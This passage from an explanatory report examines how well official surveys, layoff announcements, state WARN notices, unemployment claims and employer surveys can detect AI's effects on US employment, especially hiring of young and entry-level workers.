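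The real survey is less precise because it samples addresses in clusters and weights respondents unequally. If that raised the variance by half, the 11 percent margin would become 14 percent. A comparison group also adds error. With another 450 young workers in less exposed jobs, the margin on the change in the ratio between the groups is about 17 percent, before accounting for the survey's design.

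A gradual decline is even harder to detect. If employment falls steadily by 10 percent over a year, it is only 5 percent lower after six months. That is less than a third of the smallest decline that can be reliably detected by comparing two single months.

Researchers therefore pool months. Twelve months with 600 responses each give 7,200 responses, and the margin on a change between two years would be about 3 percent if each response were independent. But the CPS interviews a household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, and then returns for four more. The 7,200 responses would come from only about 2,000 people. If nobody's job changed between interviews, the repeated answers would add no information and the margin would be about 6 percent. (The overlap does help with changes from one month to the next, because consecutive months share about three-quarters of their households.)

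Pooling monthly data into annual averages also delays evidence of a decline. If employment starts falling in January and is 10 percent lower by December, the average for that year is only about 5 percent lower. The full decline appears in the next year's average, up to two years after it began.

### Gaps, revisions and old categories

Beech notes that the CPS response rate has declined over the past decade. The resulting loss of precision is modest. A drop from 90 to 70 percent, for example, would raise the standard error by about 13 percent. Bias would be a more serious problem if young people struggling to find work were less likely to respond. The survey would then understate the decline in young people's employment, and a larger sample would not correct the bias.

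There is no household survey data for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown. A study of employment levels loses only one point in a long series. The gap matters more for studies that compare the same person's answers in consecutive months to see who started a job, because they lose both the September-to-October and the October-to-November comparisons.

The payroll survey has a different weakness. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) corrects it using near-complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records. In September 2025, the bureau released a preliminary estimate that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000, or 0.6 percent. That is a small share of all jobs but large compared with the effects people attribute to AI. A researcher who uses the latest months before this correction may be measuring an error in the survey.

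Changes in occupation codes make it harder to check for pre-trends. The CPS switched to a new classification in January 2020, and some old occupations correspond to several new ones. Meng and Chen give each old occupation the average exposure score of its successors, weighted by their employment in 2020 to 2022. Take an old occupation whose workers would now be split 70 to 30 between jobs with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Its score is

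0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

If the cutoff for high exposure is 0.5, all these workers count as less exposed before 2020, and 70 percent count as highly exposed afterward. The break also came just before the pandemic, when employment patterns changed for other reasons.

The classification also misses new kinds of work. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes how standard sources poorly capture jobs created by new technologies. Someone hired to supervise AI agents must be counted in an existing category, so official data may show the jobs AI eliminates more clearly than the jobs it creates. The O\*NET task lists behind most exposure scores are also out of date. According to Beech, some of the data date from 2006, and the average occupation's entry is based on only 71 observations.

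Publication delays matter more as AI improves faster. Beech puts the delay for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) at four to six months. In November 2026, the QWI, the best official source on young workers' hiring, still had no data on the year in which companies began to hand long tasks to AI agents on a large scale.

### Studies that find no broad effect

These limits matter most for studies that find no effect, because a study can only rule out effects large enough for it to detect.

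The Budget Lab at Yale does the best-known work of this kind, tracking the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share in the most exposed occupations should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the labor market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In an October 14, 2026 update, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

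This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it says little about young workers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs, and that 57 percent of them work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as in the ADP data. The 11 percent fall in their employment amounts to

0.08 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.005, or half a percent of all jobs.

In national statistics, growth in employment among older workers could easily hide a decline among younger workers in the same occupations. The occupational mix also stays the same if a firm hires a senior programmer instead of a junior one, because both are programmers.

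Unemployment rates give a similar result. In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) divided workers into fifths by exposure to AI. Unemployment was rising in the most exposed fifth, but faster in the least exposed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research has since extended their analysis to 2026 and finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

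Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that the most exposed workers are better paid and more likely to have degrees than the least exposed, 70 percent of whom are men. A slump in manual work would raise unemployment in the least exposed fifth, and could hide an increase caused by AI in the most exposed fifth.

The comparison is also too imprecise to detect a small effect. If each fifth had 10,000 respondents in each period and an unemployment rate of about 4 percent, the difference between the two increases would have to exceed about 0.8 points to be statistically significant. Researchers would detect a difference of about 1.1 points four times in five. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds, who make up 8 percent of the most exposed fifth, that fifth's unemployment rate would rise by only 0.8 points, even if everyone affected became unemployed and was still counted in it.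 If three-quarters of them found other work, went back to college or had never held a job in the occupation, the increase would be 0.2 points. The study can therefore rule out a large rise in unemployment across exposed occupations, but the decline in the payroll data could be real and still not show up in the unemployment rate.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) focuses on a narrower group, using CPS data for June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that this might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

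Fairlie and Wu also addressed the problem that graduates who stop looking for work disappear from the unemployment rate. They added people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. They still found no significant increase in 2026. The comparison with other groups matters because the economy was improving, and stable graduate unemployment could otherwise conceal a loss due to AI. In September, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported mounting evidence that the labor market's recovery had regained momentum.

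The study is probably the strongest evidence that graduates did not face a sudden crisis in 2026, but it could easily miss a moderate deterioration. With a monthly sample of 600 recent graduates in the labor force and an unemployment rate of 7 percent, the rate for one summer has a standard error of at least 0.6 points. An increase of less than about 1.7 points would often go undetected, even before adding the error in the comparison groups. Young people without degrees may also be a poor comparison group. Meng and Chen cite work by Ozimek and Goldschlag that finds weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees, so comparing the two groups would partly hide a problem that affected both. Unemployment also does not capture graduates who took jobs that did not require their degree.

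The CPS result that best matches the payroll data concerns new jobs rather than unemployment. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) estimates how often young people start jobs in occupations with high and low observed exposure. The rate for less exposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month, while the rate for the most exposed fell by about half a percentage point. The relative decline was 14 percent, presumably averaged over a longer period, since a half-point drop from 2 percent would be closer to a quarter.

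The 14 percent fall was barely statistically significant, which implies a standard error of about 7 percent, roughly what you would get from comparing two periods with 400 recorded job starts each. The method would detect a real fall of 20 percent four times in five, but one of 14 percent only about half the time. The Anthropic report also allows for other explanations. Some young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or moved to a different field, and the survey can record a job change that never happened if it classifies the same job differently in two consecutive months.

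Massenkoff and McCrory found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. This is compatible with weaker hiring, for the reasons given in the first section. The official data contradict claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but not the payroll evidence of a decline in employment among young workers, because most of the null results come from methods that could easily miss a decline of that size.

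### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit for worker training, tried to count the jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

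The calculation extends the path of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present and subtracts the actual number:

33.4 million expected − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million missing.

Employment is about 1.5 million below its old trend, but it has fallen by only 0.7 million since April 2023, when it must have been about 32.6 million. The other 0.8 million are jobs that would have been added if that trend had continued, so nobody ever held them.

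The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on how fast employment is assumed to grow after 2019. If assumed annual growth is a quarter of a percentage point below the trend, expected employment nearly seven years later is about 0.6 million lower. If it is about two-thirds of a point below the trend, no jobs are missing. The table compares several baselines.

| Baseline for white-collar jobs | Expected now (millions) | Missing (millions) |
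|---|---|---|
| Path from 2005 to 2019, extended | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| The same path, but growing 0.25 points a year more slowly after 2019 | 32.8 | 0.9 |
| Level of April 2023, with no growth | 32.6 | 0.7 |
| Growth since April 2023 at the same rate as other jobs | 33.8 | 1.9 |

The last row is based on an assumed total of about 123 million other jobs in April 2023, so the 4.4 million increase is a rise of 3.6 percent. No baseline is obviously correct. Using the extended path means assuming that the workforce would have kept growing as it did before 2020, although more of the population is now retiring. Using the April 2023 baseline means assuming that office work would not have grown further, which is too pessimistic for a growing economy. But April 2023 may have been an unusually high starting point, because employers had just finished a hiring boom.

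The white-collar group contains only about a fifth of US jobs, far fewer than all office jobs. A broader definition could give a different trend and shortfall.

Measuring displacement requires an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, and none of these baselines provides one. The shortfall reflects the effects of everything that has changed white-collar employment since 2019. The report's researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute website, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", attributes the change to AI without that qualification.

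According to Irwin and Brown, the researchers also conclude that employers hired fewer workers rather than dismissing existing ones. The jobs count alone cannot show this, but evidence from other sources on people entering and leaving jobs makes reduced hiring the more likely explanation.

A second result in the report is more useful for studying AI because it compares industries where AI use is widespread with the economy as a whole. In those industries, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 40 percent of postings in an industry, they would now make up about 37 to 39 percent. The shift is small, and the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, but a general slowdown would not obviously explain the difference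 between these industries and the whole economy.

The organizations behind the report have a stake in its subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A large shortfall of entry-level jobs strengthens the case for RAISE US's programs, but AI developers have little to gain from a report that blames their products, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

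### Plans for better official data

The US government has several plans to measure AI's effects on work, but most have not yet produced data. The administration's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub is supposed to work with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to publish regular analysis of AI adoption, displaced jobs and wages. It had not yet launched when GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* proposed ways for it to collect data, and Beech still described it as a plan in August 2026.

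In the 2026 federal budget, Congress also called on BLS to track job loss, creation and displacement due to AI. In the spring, nine senators from both parties wrote to the agencies to follow up, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In June, Senators Kelly, Banks and Young introduced *S. 4742* (2026), which would authorize new labor market data collection. Another bill, S. 4476, would create a framework for AI companies to share anonymized data on how people use their systems. A House committee has approved the AWARE Act, which would require BLS to compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

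The Census Bureau could make the most valuable improvement, perhaps without a new survey, by linking firms' answers about whether they use AI to its records of the people they employ. It already has both. Researchers could then see whether hiring of young workers fell after a firm began to use AI, and whether it fell more than at similar firms that did not. Meng and Chen likewise call for linking hiring, replacement and separation records to AI use measured before the employer made its decision.

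A null result can be much more informative when it comes from linked records. The Danish research described earlier used such records, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could report that the economic effects were smaller than 1 percent. The CPS studies cannot rule out declines many times larger among young workers.

Linked records would still lack occupation and rank. Beech notes that a growing number of states require employers to include job titles, hours or work locations in the wage records they file. If enough states did so, researchers could follow junior and mid-level hiring at nearly every employer in those states, including small firms that rarely appear in payroll or résumé data, though they would still have to ask employers why a post stayed empty.

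## Employers' stated reasons and layoffs attributed to AI

Official statistics do not record why a job disappeared, but employers often give a reason when they announce a layoff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, compiles those reasons every month, and most headlines about jobs lost to AI rely on its count. In November 2026, US employers announced 75,321 job cuts and named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21 percent of all announced cuts.

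### What Challenger counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers plan, rather than the workers who have left. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists nearly 450 plans in one month. Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) reports that they covered 153,074 jobs, or about 340 per plan. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that explains economic releases to traders, describes the count as based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. It advises caution because the count combines cuts planned for the next few weeks with those planned for much later.

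Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reason an employer gives for job cuts and does not check it. Since 2023 it has listed AI separately from reasons such as economic conditions, closings and restructuring. Many companies give more than one reason. In the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for June, the cuts listed by reason add up to slightly less than the month's total, which suggests that the firm files each cut under a single reason. If so, it counts cuts made partly because of AI and partly because of weak sales entirely under one or the other.

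Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted 214,218 job cuts that employers attributed to AI since 2023. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives 71,825 up to the end of 2025, which leaves 142,393 since then.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
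| June 2026 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, while the number of cuts attributed to AI grew to 2.6 times its earlier level. The share grew faster because total announced cuts fell 41 percent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, where a wave of federal cuts in 2025 had inflated the earlier total. The number of AI-attributed cuts is therefore a better measure of the trend than the share.

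The monthly figures vary too much to track how companies use AI. May and November together account for 42 percent of the year's AI-attributed cuts, and November's total was more than 16 times October's. Employers announce a few hundred layoff plans a month, so one or two large employers can produce a surge.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of November's AI total. The consumer-goods company said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the firm's own account of the November figures, puts announced job cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, at 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If the company accounts for 14,000 of these and Challenger attributed them all to AI, its plan makes up two-thirds of the month's AI total. Spread evenly over four years, those cuts would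 come to about 290 jobs a month.

It might not require any dismissals. Suppose a workforce of 1,000 people loses 7 percent of its members to resignation and retirement each year, and the company replaces none of them. After four years

1,000 × 0.93⁴ = 748

people remain, a reduction of 25 percent and the middle of Procter & Gamble's range. The company could also abandon the plan if the technology disappoints or sales pick up. A monthly count of announcements treats all these outcomes as the same number of job cuts.

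### How large the AI-attributed cuts are

BLS estimates actual layoffs and discharges in JOLTS, its survey of job openings and turnover. There were 1.6 million in October 2026, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The year's AI-attributed cuts average 142,393 ÷ 11 = 12,945 a month, so

12,945 ÷ 1,600,000 = 0.8 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reported 1.8 million layoffs and discharges for June. Layoffs attributed to AI equal 0.7 percent of that total. Even November's unusually high figure equals 1.3 percent of a month's layoffs.

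This ratio is not the share of layoffs that AI causes, because Challenger records no reason for most layoffs. Announced cuts of every kind average about 63,000 a month, or 4 percent of layoffs and discharges. If AI were behind 21 percent of all layoffs, its share of announced cuts, it would account for about 330,000 a month. That is very unlikely, because the official figure includes people dismissed for poor performance, seasonal workers whose jobs have ended and staff let go by small restaurants and builders.

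Layoffs and discharges fell by 324,000 between October 2025 and October 2026, even as employers attributed far more cuts to AI. In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) puts the October layoff rate at 1 percent of employment, near its historic low. Job openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month, shortly before insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. AI may have kept layoffs from falling further, but it has not caused a general wave of dismissals.

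### AI as a pretext

Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". By crediting AI, a chief executive can present a cut to investors as a gain in efficiency and avoid the questions about management that would follow from admitting to overhiring in 2021 or losing customers. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover. Altman sells the technology and has reason to play down the jobs it eliminates, so his remark is weak evidence of how often this happens.

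Challenger's industry figures offer a rough check on these attributions. Employers attributed 87,699 more cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Leaving out all of November's AI-attributed cuts, the increase is still about 67,000. Until November, most of the companies that cited AI were in technology, so if AI had caused that many additional cuts, the industry's total should have risen by a similar amount. But technology companies' announced cuts rose by only about 25,000, and those of financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately, by about 11,000.

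At least 31,000 of the additional AI-attributed cuts therefore have no matching increase in those two industries. Some may have been in other industries. Companies may also have attributed to AI some cuts they would once have called restructuring, or their other reasons for cutting may have become less important as AI became a real reason. It is impossible to tell from the totals which explanations are right, but they show that AI-attributed cuts can rise much more than total cuts.

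When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was a transformative technology that called for a leaner company. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and pointed to layers of staff added during years of rapid growth. Around the same time, Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told Bloomberg that some industries were correcting after the pandemic hiring boom.

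Even employers who sincerely attribute layoffs to AI can mean different things. In June, Challenger described technology companies as automating roles, restructuring around AI and moving money toward new capabilities. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centers may give the same reason as one whose software now does the work. The claim that AI has replaced workers is more credible when the company can name the tasks that software has taken over. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, says that the labor data do not show AI replacing workers on a mass scale.

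### Why companies may keep quiet

Companies also have reasons not to cite AI when they explain layoffs. Telling the public that software has replaced employees can damage a company's reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out. It can also alarm the remaining staff, whose cooperation the company needs to introduce the tools. And a company may not know whether AI caused its layoffs if it adopted AI, lost a contract and merged two departments in the same year.

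The largest omission from Challenger's count is jobs that companies never fill or create, which it would miss even if every employer were candid about layoffs. The count therefore probably misses most of whatever effect AI has had on young workers, whose losses come mainly from reduced hiring. Some employers overstate AI's role by using it as a pretext for layoffs, while others understate it by not mentioning AI. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct the total.

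### What layoff notices have revealed

Governments can require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a layoff, while companies can choose whether to mention it in a press release. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 staff must give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects 50 or more people at one site. New York's law covers employers with at least 50 staff and layoffs of 25 people or a third of a site's workforce, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A company that dismisses 20 people from an office of 500 does not have to file under either law.

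In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reports. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). They may still have answered accurately, since a bank can introduce AI in one department and close another for unrelated reasons.

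A result of zero is still surprising. If automation had contributed to the layoffs at just 2 percent of such companies, and all of them answered accurately, the chance of 160 notices without a single tick would be

0.98¹⁶⁰ = 0.04, or 4 percent.

Nationally, employers attributed about 5 percent of announced cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. That share is only loosely comparable with the New York figure, because Challenger counts jobs while New York's figure is based on companies, and a few large employers could account for most of the AI-attributed jobs. But companies filling out New York's form only have to report whether technology contributed to the layoffs, so even a minor role would count. Either AI played almost no part in New York's mass layoffs that year, or companies are less willing to name it on an official form than in a message to investors.

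Other states are trying to get better information about AI's role in layoffs. By December 2026, three states required employers to disclose that role, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York's legislature had also passed an AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. In August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). California's governor gave a state agency 180 days to recommend changes to the state's layoff-notice law, according to *Is California a preview of what AI does* (Human Resources Director).

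A California bill, SB 951, went further. According to a California Legislature analysis, employers would have to notify the government when they stopped hiring because of AI, and the state would publish the notices and compile a report. This would cover some of the jobs that layoff notices miss. However, a later California Legislature analysis defines technological displacement as layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. An employer that dismissed 60 people, 50 because of software and 10 because of falling sales, could argue that the rule did not apply. Few companies tick a box that requires only that automation contributed to layoffs, so this stricter definition would probably produce very few notices.

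Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that employers report AI-related job effects to the federal government. Like the bills on official statistics, their proposal lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that Congress was still weighing bills on AI layoffs in late October 2026, including a new one from Senator Ron Wyden that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

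### Unemployment claims in California

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by looking at who loses a job. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, using claims for unemployment benefits rather than layoff notices. Each person who files a claim picks their previous occupation from a menu. The researchers then score the occupation's exposure using both the β measure and a measure based on Claude use, and call occupations with scores in the top quarter highly exposed.

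They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Highly exposed occupations produced 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019. The increase is not statistically significant and could reflect more people holding such jobs. If employment in exposed occupations had grown about 9 percent faster than total employment, an exposed worker's risk of filing a claim would have stayed the same relative to the average worker's.

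Unemployment claims from college graduates in occupations highly exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers in less exposed occupations did not. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50 percent, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker*. Claims were also elevated in the information industry and in professional services.

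When this increase began, technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, and few had yet reorganized around AI. Its timing therefore fits the end of the hiring boom better than it fits AI. Hyman and colleagues note that the end of the boom is less able to explain why the increase persisted into 2026, but they do not conclude that AI caused it. About 46 percent of claimants from highly exposed jobs also had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 6 percent from the least exposed, so a slump in graduate jobs would look like an effect of AI even if AI did not cause it.

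To test whether their method could detect AI-related layoffs, the researchers looked at large layoff announcements that seemed most plausibly linked to AI. Claims from workers highly exposed to AI spiked after these announcements. This shows that the data can be used to detect large layoffs of office workers, but it doesn't show that the companies' explanations were true.

Claims data omit some of the most relevant people. A claimant needs enough previous earnings to qualify, so a graduate who has never found a job does not appear. Many others find work before they file. Benefits are capped at $450 a week, about 16 percent of the pay of an engineer who earned $150,000 a year, so some well-paid workers may not file. Exposed workers do file in large numbers, however, and a sudden statewide wave of AI layoffs would be easy to see in these data.

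### What executives report afterward

Surveys can ask employers about AI's overall effect on their headcount, including posts they never filled. About a year ago, 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months. In this year's survey, 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

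Fewer than half as many respondents reported a reduction as had predicted one. The two surveys may not have reached the same companies, so this comparison does not directly measure the forecasts' accuracy. It is still a good reason to discount executives' plans, including the plans to cut junior roles described earlier. Now 39 percent of respondents expect AI to reduce headcount over the next year, so they have not become more cautious. If the ratio of reported to predicted reductions stayed the same, about 17 percent would report one.

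The 14 percent is also far above the zero in New York's notices. At 14 percent, about 22 of the 160 companies would have ticked the box. Part of the difference is real, because a company can shrink through resignations without filing a notice, and McKinsey's respondents may use AI more than the average employer. But the New York companies were all making mass layoffs, so AI-related reductions should be more likely among them. The gap suggests that some employers report AI-related reductions in surveys but leave them off public forms.

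The 14 percent is a share of companies, not jobs. A bank that cut 2 percent of its staff because of AI and a call center that cut half would each count once. Respondents also have to guess how many people they would employ without AI, and they have no comparison group.

### Which ranks lose jobs

None of the layoff counts separates junior from mid-level losses. Challenger publishes its figures by industry, state and reason, and New York's automation question covers each layoff as a whole. California's claims data include age and education but not seniority. The Next Web (2026) reports that the claims showed no unusually large increase in any age group, which fits the payroll evidence that weaker hiring, rather than dismissals, hurt young workers' employment.

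Rike and Buchanan report that the consultancy Bain, in a survey of employers, found that junior engineers now make up less than a fifth of software teams, down from a third. The share of companies with a traditional pyramid, in which many juniors support a few seniors, fell from 66 to 29 percent in two years. This is further evidence against the claim that firms are replacing mid-level staff with juniors, although Bain advises companies on such reorganizations and the figures do not isolate AI's effect.

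Mid-level staff may be losing jobs as well. In data from the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry, two-fifths of employees say their companies have removed layers of management since 2023. But managers are only part of the mid-level workforce, and Bain's figures for software teams do not separate mid-level engineers from senior ones. If a team of nine with three juniors shrinks to five with one, the junior share falls from 33 to 20 percent. The team has also lost two of its six more experienced engineers, and the junior share does not show whether they were mid-level or senior.
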